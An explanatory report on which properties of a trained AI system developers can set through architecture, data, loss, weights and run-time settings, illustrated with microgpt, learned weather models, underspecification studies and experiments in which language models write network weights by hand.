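# What developers can and cannot set in a trained AI system when they hold its code and weights

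## Code, weights and the levers a developer holds

An AI system such as ChatGPT is a computer program, and the company that built it holds all of its files. With most software, whoever holds the files can decide what the program does. A payroll program, for example, deducts tax at a certain rate because a line in it gives that rate, and anyone who holds the file can find the line and change the number.

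*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzes a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. A third of respondents thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 21% thought that a chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 39% correctly answered that such systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. Some people who would have answered correctly still assume that someone understands how chatbots work. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott compares this to the usual attitude to a toaster oven, which most owners couldn't explain but assume that someone could.

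Developers understand the code of their AI systems, but what a system does depends mostly on its weights, a huge collection of numbers that an automatic procedure finds during training. No line of the code specifies what the system pursues. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI held every file of that model, and an engineer could have fixed the shortfall within hours if a single line had caused it.

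### What the files contain

The smallest complete example is microgpt, which the programmer Andrej Karpathy published on 12 February 2026. It is a tiny member of the GPT family, the networks behind ChatGPT. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) fits the data handling, the network, the training loop and the code for using the result into one file of 200 lines. Karpathy considers everything that larger systems add to be "just efficiency". The program trains on 32,000 names and then makes up new ones.

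Part of that file defines the architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations that use the weights. In microgpt, the operations turn each letter into a list of 16 numbers, multiply and add those numbers, mix in results from earlier letters, and produce a score for each of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for where a name starts or stops). The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post, gives the number of weights as 4,192. The architecture determines that number and where each weight enters the arithmetic, but not the weights' values.

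The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of a network. In the code, a weight is a number that multiplies another number.

Larger systems keep code and weights in separate files. One Qwen model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face comes with a 28-line file that names the architecture and its dimensions, a 7-line file of default settings, files for splitting text into pieces, and the weights in four parts. OpenAI offers the weights of its open model gpt-oss separately from the example code for running them.

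The code for a language model is short. Carlini, in *chat gpt 2 in c*, wrote a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The network's layout takes 600 of those bytes, about as much text as a paragraph of English. A fuller system needs more code, but still little by the standards of commercial software. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a Karpathy project of around 8,000 lines that trains a small ChatGPT-style model and gives it a web page.

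Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Reading them aloud at one per second would take almost 89,000 years. When the company released the weights in July 2026, the files came to 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or a little over half a byte per weight.

Nor does a weight's position in the table carry a meaning, as the position of the tax rate does in a payroll file. Take two neurons (nodes) in the same layer of a network and swap them, together with all their connections. The table of weights is now different and the network computes exactly what it computed before. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, write this as

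f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x,

where θ is the whole table and ρ is the reshuffling. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so that many different tables all give the same behaviour. (How much a developer can learn from the table anyway, and so whether having the weights makes control easy, is in dispute.)

### One training step

At the start, microgpt's weights are random numbers and its output is noise. The training script then repeats the same step 1,000 times, using one name from the list each time.

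For the name Emma, the network has to predict which symbol comes after the start marker, which after "e", which after "em", and so on up to the end of the name. For each prediction, it takes the letters so far as input and outputs a probability for each of the 27 symbols. The script then computes a loss, a score for how far off the network was. If the network gave probability p to the symbol that actually came next, the loss is −ln p. The loss for the whole name is the average of these losses.

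A network that assigns each of the 27 symbols a probability of 1/27 has a loss of 3.30, which is about microgpt's starting loss. The Daily Compress reports a loss of roughly 2.37 after 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 11 for the right symbol. The gain is modest, but names are hard to predict, and no network could bring the loss near zero.

Next the script computes the gradient. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is a slope: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put. The script then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss,

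w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with L for the loss and η for the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.005. This is gradient descent. (microgpt uses a refinement by the name of Adam, which adapts the step for each weight to its recent slopes.) Trott likens the weights to knobs, like the temperature control in a shower, which the error signal turns a little at a time. Over the full run the script makes about four million of these small turns. Karpathy wrote the rule for making them and chose none of them individually.

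Training a large language model begins with the same kind of step, on vastly more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training follow. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general-purpose model on radiological images.

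Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces outputs, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. This score is called a reward, unlike a loss, which training lowers. The reward may reflect which of two answers people preferred or the result of a mechanical check, such as whether a sum is correct. It affects the network only by changing the weights, so a developer can delete the code that computes the reward once training ends, and the network will run exactly as before.

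### Using the finished network

From then on, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. To make up a name, microgpt begins with the start marker and computes its 27 probabilities. The program draws one symbol at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the network again on the longer string. It repeats this until it draws the end marker. Kimi K3 produces text by the same loop. Its vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, and each new token can depend on about a million earlier ones.

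The network in this loop computes a policy, a function from what a system observes to what it does. A chatbot observes the conversation so far, and its action is the next token. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, some of the tokens are commands that other software executes. The term "policy" here covers whatever the architecture and weights compute, even if nobody decided on it.

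The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples came from. For microgpt, it is the kind of name found on Karpathy's list, such as "Emma". If a user has the program continue the string "xqzzv", the network still produces 27 probabilities, because its arithmetic works on any letters. But no training step scored the network on anything like that string, so its output is a by-product of adjustments made for other cases.

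### The five levers and when they act

In this report, a lever is something a developer can change directly. The five levers are the architecture, the training data, the loss or reward, the weights, and the run-time settings.

The developer chooses the architecture before training, and it applies throughout training and later use. The developer also chooses data before training, then again for each round of fine-tuning, when a small set of hand-picked examples may follow trillions that weren't hand-picked. The loss or reward is applied only during training. Trott gives nearly the same list of what engineers set when they train a language model (data, objective, architecture, and the random initial weights) and adds that they typically don't control the particular mechanisms that form inside it.

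After training, the developer can still edit the weights directly, by choosing the new numbers or a rule for changing them. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but in that case the developer chooses examples and a score, and gradient descent determines the numbers.

Developers can choose run-time settings each time the system runs. These include the prompt and the temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. The surrounding program may also restrict which outputs it lets through. Kimi K3 also has a setting for how long it works on a problem before it answers, which can be low, high or max.

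xAI pulled this lever in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok 4, asked for its opinion, had taken to searching for what Elon Musk or the company had said on the subject. The company added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, requiring responses to stem from "independent analysis". Willison (2025) recorded the edit, which touched no weights at all.

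Developers can revise some of these settings much more easily than others. A new prompt takes effect in the next conversation, but a new architecture usually means training again from the beginning. That takes four hours and about $100 for the small nanochat model. For a leading general-purpose system, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

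### Three grades of control and six properties

A developer can change part of a system without knowing what the change will do. Developers' knowledge of these effects comes in three levels.

A property is guaranteed if it holds for every input and someone can show this from the code or by proof. For example, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display will never show a nine-digit number, and we can know this without testing it.

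A measured property is one that developers know only from tests, at a stated rate, on the inputs they tested. Similarly, a seed supplier that prints "90% germination" on a packet has sown a sample under certain conditions and counted the seedlings. The figure may be accurate and useful, but a gardener with heavy soil and a cold spring may still get 60%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet their specifications. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

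A property is unsettled with respect to a lever if no known use of that lever sets it reliably. A shopkeeper can set a new cashier's hours and wages, call former employers, and watch the till for a month. None of this settles whether the cashier will take a large sum of money when nobody would notice it was gone. The cashier may well be honest, but not because of anything the shopkeeper did.

A grade always belongs to a lever and a property together. The same property can be unsettled as far as the training data go and guaranteed by a run-time setting, so it makes little sense to ask how controllable a system is without saying in which respect. Six respects cover most of what a developer might want to set:

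1. The form of the output, meaning what can come out at all. Whatever its weights, microgpt produces one of 27 symbols at a time.
2. The computation spent on an answer. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, and longer answers take more tokens.
3. The knowledge held, such as whether a medical chatbot has any information about a drug that came out last year.
4. Skill, or how well the system can do a task like translating a contract or finding a bug.
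5. Conduct in situations like those trained on. This is about what the system does with its knowledge and skill: whether it admits that it doesn't know, say, or keeps to the task the user gave it.
6. Conduct in new situations, which is the same question asked outside the training distribution.

A model's skills often don't determine its conduct. For example, a model that can find security holes in a company's network can use the same skill to report them or to exploit them.

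The last two properties are harder to tell apart than they appear in the list. Anyone can check whether a name was among the 32,000 in microgpt's training data. There is no comparable way to check whether a situation is new to a system trained on a large share of the internet and then on further rounds of chosen examples. A request that seems ordinary to the person typing it may differ from everything the training covered in the one respect that matters.

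## Written equations and learned functions

A simulator is a program that computes how something changes from equations its authors wrote. One of the simplest is for a ball that someone drops from a height h, ignoring the air. The ball lands after

t = √(2h/g)

seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On Earth g is 9.81 metres per second squared, so a 10-metre fall takes 1.43 seconds. On the Moon g is 1.62. A developer who wants lunar falls changes that one number in the program, which then gives 3.51 seconds for the same height. Nobody has to go to the Moon to check that the new version follows the equation, at this height or any other.

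Suppose another developer doesn't know the equation but has timed thousands of drops on Earth, from heights of 1 to 20 metres. She trains a small network to predict the time from the height, and it becomes accurate to a hundredth of a second. If she then wants times for falls on the Moon, she can't just change g, because none of the weights holds its value. Gravity was the same in every drop, so the network only had to reproduce the curve t = 0.45√h, and the weights that give the curve its shape also include the effect of gravity. Multiplying every output by 2.46 would give the right lunar times, but she would need the equation to know that.

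Without it, she can collect lunar drops and train on those, or she can make g a second input and train on drops under many different gravities. Either may work well, but she can only find out how accurate the network's lunar times are by testing it.

Training on new data can make a learned function much more accurate. *A Minimal Optical-Flow Representation for Vision-Based Tactile Rotation Classification in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes classifiers that use a robot's touch sensor to recognise how an object in its grip rotates. The best one uses decision trees instead of a neural network. When trained only on Earth data, it was 94.4% accurate under Earth gravity, 81.7% under lunar gravity and 75.9% in orbit. When trained on data from Earth, Mars, the Moon and orbit, it was 96.8% accurate under lunar gravity.

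Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Semigroup-JEPA*, took the other route and made g an input to networks that predict how simulated objects fall and bounce. In one set of experiments the training gravities clustered around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test gravities ran from −2 to 10. For a simplified, linear version of the problem, the team proved an upper limit on the error of a single prediction step. For free flight, it grows in proportion to

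√(1 + (g − μ)²/σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training gravities. This factor is 1 at g = 4, about 4.9 for the Moon and 11.7 for Earth. The developer can type in any g she likes, but the guarantee gets weaker the further she goes from the training data. The tests were encouraging in relative terms and modest in absolute ones. A simulated robot arm that used the network's features caught 23.3% of balls across the test gravities, up from 9.5% with an older network.

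Video generators, which turn a prompt and a starting image into a short clip, have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) had six of them show a ball falling from a known height, and calculated g from the time it took. The averages lay between 1.51 and 2.27 m/s², much nearer to the Moon's gravity than to Earth's. Slow motion doesn't explain this, because when two balls fell side by side from different heights, they often took different times to cover the same distance, so no single value of g fits both balls in such a clip.

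Adding the ball's exact height and size to the prompt raised the average for the generator Wan 5B from 1.81 to 2.06, but lowered it for Google's Veo 3 from 2.27 to 1.63. Fine-tuning Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips worked much better, raising its average to 6.43, though individual results ranged from 1.24 to 16.64.

Accurate predictions are poor evidence that a network contains the underlying law in some hidden form that a developer could find and change. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on a network that predicted the orbits of planets very well. When the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that differed for each subset of the data.

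### Two kinds of weather model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an atmospheric simulator called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its developers write the equations of motion, choose how fine a grid to solve them on, and add approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid. Earth's rotation rate appears in these equations as a number, Ω. Away from the equator, pressure differences and the effect of rotation nearly balance in large-scale winds, and the balanced wind speed at latitude φ is proportional to 1/(2Ω sin φ). If a developer doubled Ω, the balanced wind speed for the same pressure pattern would halve.

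Learned weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast are networks trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere. Their developers choose the architecture, the years of data and the loss, but have no Ω to change. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) finds that forecasts from GraphCast and two other learned models still keep to the balance about as closely as ERA5 does, once ERA5 is smoothed to the models' level of detail. So a system can follow a law quite well without giving its developer any way to adjust that law.

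Most learned weather models still depend partly on physical ones, because they start from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines observations with a short physical forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that predicts directly from the observations, without that estimate.

Learned weather models run in minutes on a single graphics chip and often beat physical models on average scores, but their accuracy on extremes is disputed. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with ECMWF's physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further an event exceeded the previous record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang's team took this as a sign that the structure of such models limits their ability to extrapolate.

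Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that the loss can produce this pattern by itself. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast an average. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35°C, which is five degrees too low whenever the high reaches 40°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares models after applying the same kind of statistical recalibration to each. GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, were then the most informative about extremes in most settings.

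Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, because their developers chose training methods that target the whole range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with the IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The error figures below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

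| System | Error over the whole range of temperatures | Error in the probability of a heat record | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (physical) | baseline | baseline | 39–45% |
| IFS with a fitted correction | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% |

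London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, and every forecast in the IFS ensemble was too low, even 12 hours ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 tropical cyclones, reports that two learned ensembles beat the IFS by a wider margin near the storms than worldwide.

Learned weather models do less well on wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles. The smallest, GenCast-mini, had a 29% higher error than the IFS when forecasting wind records two days ahead. All four did better than the IFS on heat, even for thresholds well beyond the old records. But only 28 cases passed the most extreme of these thresholds, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

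The comparison also depends on which data are taken as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis for the same year, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The learned models had a clear lead when measured against the operational analysis, but it mostly disappeared when they were measured against ERA5. Measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, they led again, by a somewhat smaller margin.

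These results count against the claim that learned models generally fail beyond past records, at least for temperature. They are weaker evidence about conditions outside the training distribution because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. For example, a record afternoon temperature in London could be normal in Seville.

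Learned models can also violate physical laws while forecasting well. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) tracks the total mass of air and water over ten-day forecasts. GraphCast lost dry air and created water, and another learned model, Pangu-Weather, dried out the atmosphere. The choice of loss seems to matter here too. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), most models trained on squared error lost kinetic energy during the forecast, while one trained on a probabilistic score gained it. The data is part of the problem, since ERA5 doesn't strictly conserve mass and energy either, as *WIND* (2026) notes. Developers can penalize violations in the loss or build in layers that enforce a conservation law.

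The hybrid NeuralGCM combines a written solver for the motion of the atmosphere with learned components. Its totals hardly drifted in the PhysMetrics.Weather tests, while the IFS lost a little water and energy. The corrected IFS in the table is a simpler hybrid. Wessel's team took the average of the physical ensemble, multiplied it by one fitted number, added another, and adjusted for the season and the spread of the forecasts. This removed most of the missed records, but the corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred.

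### Where the objective is

A weather network's developers do write down an objective of sorts, the loss. For n training examples it has the form

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(w; xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(w; xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the gap between them. L is an average over the examples, and it places no direct constraint on outputs for any other input. The developer with the ball data could train two networks that agree to the millisecond from 1 to 20 metres and differ by a full second at 200 metres. Both would have the same loss.

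In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on fresh examples from the training distribution. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times with the same code and photos, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights. On ordinary test photos, the networks had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's rank on ordinary photos was little help in predicting its rank on damaged ones.

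The spread shows that the training procedure did not determine how the network would handle pixelated photos. The fall in accuracy alone would only show that these photos are hard.

The same team found this in language models. They trained the model BERT five times, fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and got networks of nearly equal quality. They then compared how similar each network rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to the same sentence about a professional, such as a doctor. Across the networks, the correlation between the difference in these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and nobody had chosen any of those values.

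What larger models learn may depend less on the random seed in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, only the larger models' predictions became more alike again. This result doesn't show how similarly the models would act in situations unlike the test text.

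A developer could also train many copies and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This works if that copy keeps its advantage on other data, which it sometimes doesn't. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) ranks networks by how often one can prove that a small change to the input won't change the answer. The correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for networks that read handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for a dataset called Mars Frost.

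For a system that acts, the corresponding question is what it pursues. Its effective objective is whatever its behaviour in fact pursues across situations, regardless of the score its developers used in training. Consider a slot machine with two arms, where the left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. A network with no inputs and a single weight w pulls the left arm with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

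After each pull, a standard reinforcement learning rule moves w in the direction that makes the chosen arm more likely, in proportion to the reward. A left pull has a reward of 1, so it raises w by η(1 − p), where η is the step size. A right pull has a reward of 0, so it leaves w unchanged. Over many pulls, w rises until p is, say, 0.999, and the developer stops training.

Now suppose someone swaps the rewards. The network still pulls the left arm 999 times in 1,000 and gets almost no reward, because the formula for p contains w but not the rewards, which affected p only by changing w during training. Turning training back on helps only slowly. Left pulls now give a reward of 0, which leaves w unchanged, and the network pulls the right arm, which would correct w, only about once in 1,000 tries.

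Before the swap, "pull the left arm" and "pull the arm that pays" described the network's behaviour equally well. Both rules led to the same pulls and rewards, so training couldn't favour one over the other.

A trained network can sometimes pursue reward. For example, a developer might give a network a memory, feed it the payoff of each pull as an input, and occasionally swap the arms during training. Even with its weights fixed, such a network can pull the losing arm a few times after a swap and then switch to the other. Its effective objective is something like "pull whichever arm has been paying". The rewards and the update rule can be the same as before. The difference comes from what the network observes and which situations it trained on.

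### Where the contrast weakens

Written programs can be wrong too. If a programmer types 9.18 instead of 9.81 in the falling-ball simulator, it computes 1.48 seconds for a 10-metre fall instead of 1.43. A simulator that leaves out air resistance also gives 1.43 seconds for a feather, though a real feather takes longer. Both programs do exactly what their code specifies, just as a network computes exactly what its weights determine. The advantage of the written program is that a person can find the mistake and know what a correction will do.

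Many simulators contain numbers fitted to data, and these can be as underspecified as a network's weights. D'Amour's team show this with a standard model of epidemics, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. If cases grow by 0.3 per day, the disease might have β = 1.3 and D = 1, or β = 0.35 and D = 20. The model's equations give a peak of about 3% of the population infected in the first case and 58% in the second. Epidemiologists can narrow this down with outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious, because they know what D represents.

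Outcomes can be hard to predict even when the equations are known. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting conditions grow into quite different weather, which is why ECMWF runs its simulator 50 times. The simulator's developers can guarantee which equations it solves, but they have to measure how good its forecasts are, just as the developers of learned models do.

Finally, some systems do use a written score when they act. A planner is a program that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action with the best score. With the falling-ball simulator, a planner could search for the height from which a ball lands after 2 seconds, using the score −(t − 2)². It would find 19.6 metres. If the developer changes the 2 to a 3, the next search gives 44.1 metres, without any training. The objective of such a planner is written in a line of code, and the main risk is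 that the line doesn't capture what the developer wanted.

Powerful planners often combine written and learned parts. The Go program AlphaGo searched through possible moves and judged positions in two ways. It played games out to the end, where a written rule scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and it used a network that had learned to estimate who would win. If a developer reversed the rule so that a loss scored +1, the scores from the played-out games would reverse immediately, but the network would still give higher scores to positions that lead to a win until someone retrained it.

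Language model developers use a simpler kind of search, in which the model writes several answers and the program always returns the one with the highest score. But the score often comes from another trained network, and in that case no line of code specifies what makes an answer score highly.

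## Written and trained weights in the same network

A network's weights don't have to come from training. The developer with the falling balls could in principle type in every weight herself, and she would then know why each number is there. Networks themselves may be hard to control, or the difficulty may only be that training produces weights nobody can explain. One way to find out is to set the weights of a single network both by hand and by training.

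Setting weights by hand is easiest for rules about whole numbers. Many networks use neurons that compute relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a recipe for building rules from such neurons. Suppose f is the number of units of fuel in a taxi's tank, and a rule applies when f is at least 3. Then

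relu(f − 2) − relu(f − 3)

is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. With 2 units of fuel it is 0 − 0, with 3 units it is 1 − 0, and with 7 units it is 5 − 4. If g₁ and g₂ are two conditions of this kind, a neuron in the next layer can compute relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both hold. A large weight from that neuron to one of the outputs then makes the network choose the corresponding action. To move the threshold from 3 to 5, the developer changes the 2 to a 4 and the 3 to a 5, and she knows exactly what that will do.

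Researchers have built networks like this for decades. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) cites KBANN, a 1994 system that turned logical rules into the layout and starting weights of a network. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, takes a program in a small formal language called RASP and outputs the weights of a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that carries out the program. Its developers wanted networks with known mechanisms so they could test methods for interpreting other networks. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently constructed by hand the layers in which a transformer stores facts.

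Older work shows that a very small network with hand-written weights can run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, without error. Networks of that size rarely learn to do this when trained on examples.

### A Breakout network in one reply

Tracr needs a formal program as input. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a language model can work from a description of the task instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of a game and the layout of a network whose weights were all zero, and Astra replied with a full set of weights. Astra could not run code, train the network or test it. The team calls this weight-space programming, and uses the same term for identifying and repairing networks that someone else has trained.

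Their best-known example is a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout, with a ball, a paddle and bricks on a 10×10 grid. The network has 600 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and six outputs, for a total of 20,486 weights. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reviews the experiments and reports that the written network averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 games. A network with the same layout scored 25.3 after the MIT team trained it for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

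That gap is poor evidence that writing beats training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Alan Turing Institute, points out that other researchers got about 679 points from a well-tuned version of PPO, though those researchers may have counted points differently. The trained networks also kept their lead in the two other games that the MIT team tried. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) gives the scores as 89 against 53 in Seaquest and 55 against 53 in Asterix.

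The ability is real, however. In the Turing group's three attempts at Breakout, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra had not memorised a Breakout network, the group also asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 points. The network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either version.

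Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's original network are non-zero. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four more work out the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing connects the bricks to the choice of move. The weights into the second layer have values in the hundreds, so its neurons act as on/off switches. In a network of the same layout trained with PPO, nearly every weight is non-zero, and the median size is 0.08.

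Goworek and colleagues then tested whether the network could be turned back into code. They gave its weights and the rules of the game to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. They let both analyse the weights with Python but forbade them to run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The method also worked on much worse networks, including one that scored about 1 point, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

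Ordinary code still worked better than written weights. Astra's Breakout program scored 696, while its networks averaged 457. The difference was far larger for earlier models. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580 and a network that scored 31. The models could evidently work out how to play before they could write a network that did it.

A language model can build larger networks by writing code that generates the weights instead of typing out each one. The MIT team let Astra use Python to build a network for Go on a 9×9 board, and it constructed one with 1.5 million weights. Maier reports that when Astra built the network without any test runs, it won 26% to 43% of its games against trained networks of the same size. When Astra could run its network 50 times while writing it, the share rose to 70% to 79%. As with Breakout, Astra first designed a program, which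 identified stones in danger of capture, for example, and then put it into weights.

### Handwritten digits

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but nobody has such rules for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues also tried this task. Astra had to write a network that identifies the digit in a 28×28-pixel image, again without tools and without seeing any of the images.

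Its three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of 10,000 test images correctly, where guessing would get about 10%. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. A much simpler method, which averages all the training images of each digit and picks the average closest to the new image, got 82%. A network with the same layout as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images, got 97%.

The two better methods had the images and Astra didn't, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in information. Using the information in examples is also the usual reason for training a network. Most people can recognise a 9 in a stranger's handwriting, but few could write a rule that separates every 9 from every 4. With enough labelled images, training can find weights that separate them fairly well without anyone stating the rule.

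### Twenty unpublished games

Lehmann compared written and trained weights in one fixed network, on 20 puzzle games that had never been public. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and chooses among up to eight actions. One game involves a maze, and another requires matching colours within a limited number of moves. Each game has 6 to 12 levels, and Lehmann withheld about half of them, always including the last. Nearly all the games come in ten visual versions, which turn the board, redraw the objects or swap the colours. Lehmann withheld half of these versions too.

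The network has 57,289 weights. Lehmann designed it so that a person could in principle set them by hand. One part repeats the same small operation 128 times per move, so it can start from one cell of a maze and mark every cell within reach.

Nine language models wrote weights for this network. They received each game's source code, but not the withheld levels or any solving code. Each model returned a script that constructs the weights, and the study's rules banned training, search and simulation in that script. A model could revise its script up to three times after seeing how its network did on the shown levels. The four strongest models also wrote ordinary Python programs to play the games, under the same conditions. Lehmann then trained the same network on the shown levels by several methods, including reinforcement learning and imitation of a perfect player.

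| Player | Success on withheld levels |
|---|---|
| Python programs from the four strongest models | 97–100% |
| Fixed network, weights written by the same four models | 33–56% |
| Fixed network, trained on the shown levels | at most 11% |
| Fixed network, trained on all levels, including the withheld ones | 90% |

The written weights did much better than the trained ones in the third row, but the language models had read the rules of each game, while training used only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations on them. Many different rules are compatible with so few positions. The last row supports this explanation. When Lehmann added the withheld levels to the training data, the same network solved 90% of them, so it could represent a good policy and gradient descent could find one. That 90% doesn't measure generalisation, because the network had trained on the test levels, but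 it does show that the written weights, at 56% or less, were well below what the network is capable of.

Changing a game's look affected the trained networks more than changing the level affected the written ones. The imitation learner solved 92% of the shown levels in the visual versions it had trained on, and 13% of the same levels in the other versions. The written weights lost between 1 and 8 percentage points. Even the network trained on every level in every version fell from 90% to 26% when Lehmann swapped the colours in a new way. Its training had not required it to treat colours as interchangeable. The language models had information indicating that colours were interchangeable, since the source code showed several versions and the instructions mentioned unseen ones.

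A developer can try to convey the same fact through data, by randomly shuffling the colours during training. This made the network insensitive to colour, but it solved only about 20% of its training levels within Lehmann's training budget.

The gap between programs and written weights grew as the games got harder. The four main models' networks solved 89% of levels in the easy games, 40% in the medium ones, 27% in the hard ones and none in the single very hard game, while their programs stayed above 95% throughout. Much of the gap came from the fixed network layout. When the models could design their own networks, they reached 68–90%. In those networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks programs in network form. Ordinary programs under similar limits on loops and computation still did better,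 scoring 91% compared with the networks' average of 79%.

Lehmann could also examine the written networks part by part, like programs. The language models had explained what each part did, and Lehmann tested those explanations on five of the best networks by writing down what should happen if a given part were switched off, then setting its weights to zero. Fourteen of the 17 predictions were right. In one maze game, removing the part that marks reachable cells cut the success rate from 97% to zero.

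### Training a written network further

Written weights would be more useful if training could improve a network after a language model had written the known rules into it. Lehmann tried this with PPO on six of the games. Astra's networks solved 61% of the withheld levels before training and 2% after a single update based on 8,192 moves.

The update did this damage because the written weights were extremely fragile, often relying on exact zeros and on large numbers that cancel out. When Lehmann added random noise about one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight to 18 written networks, their success rate fell from 51% to 31%. With noise a thousand times larger, it fell to 5%. A random change as large as PPO's first update did about as much harm as the update itself, so the direction PPO chose hardly mattered.

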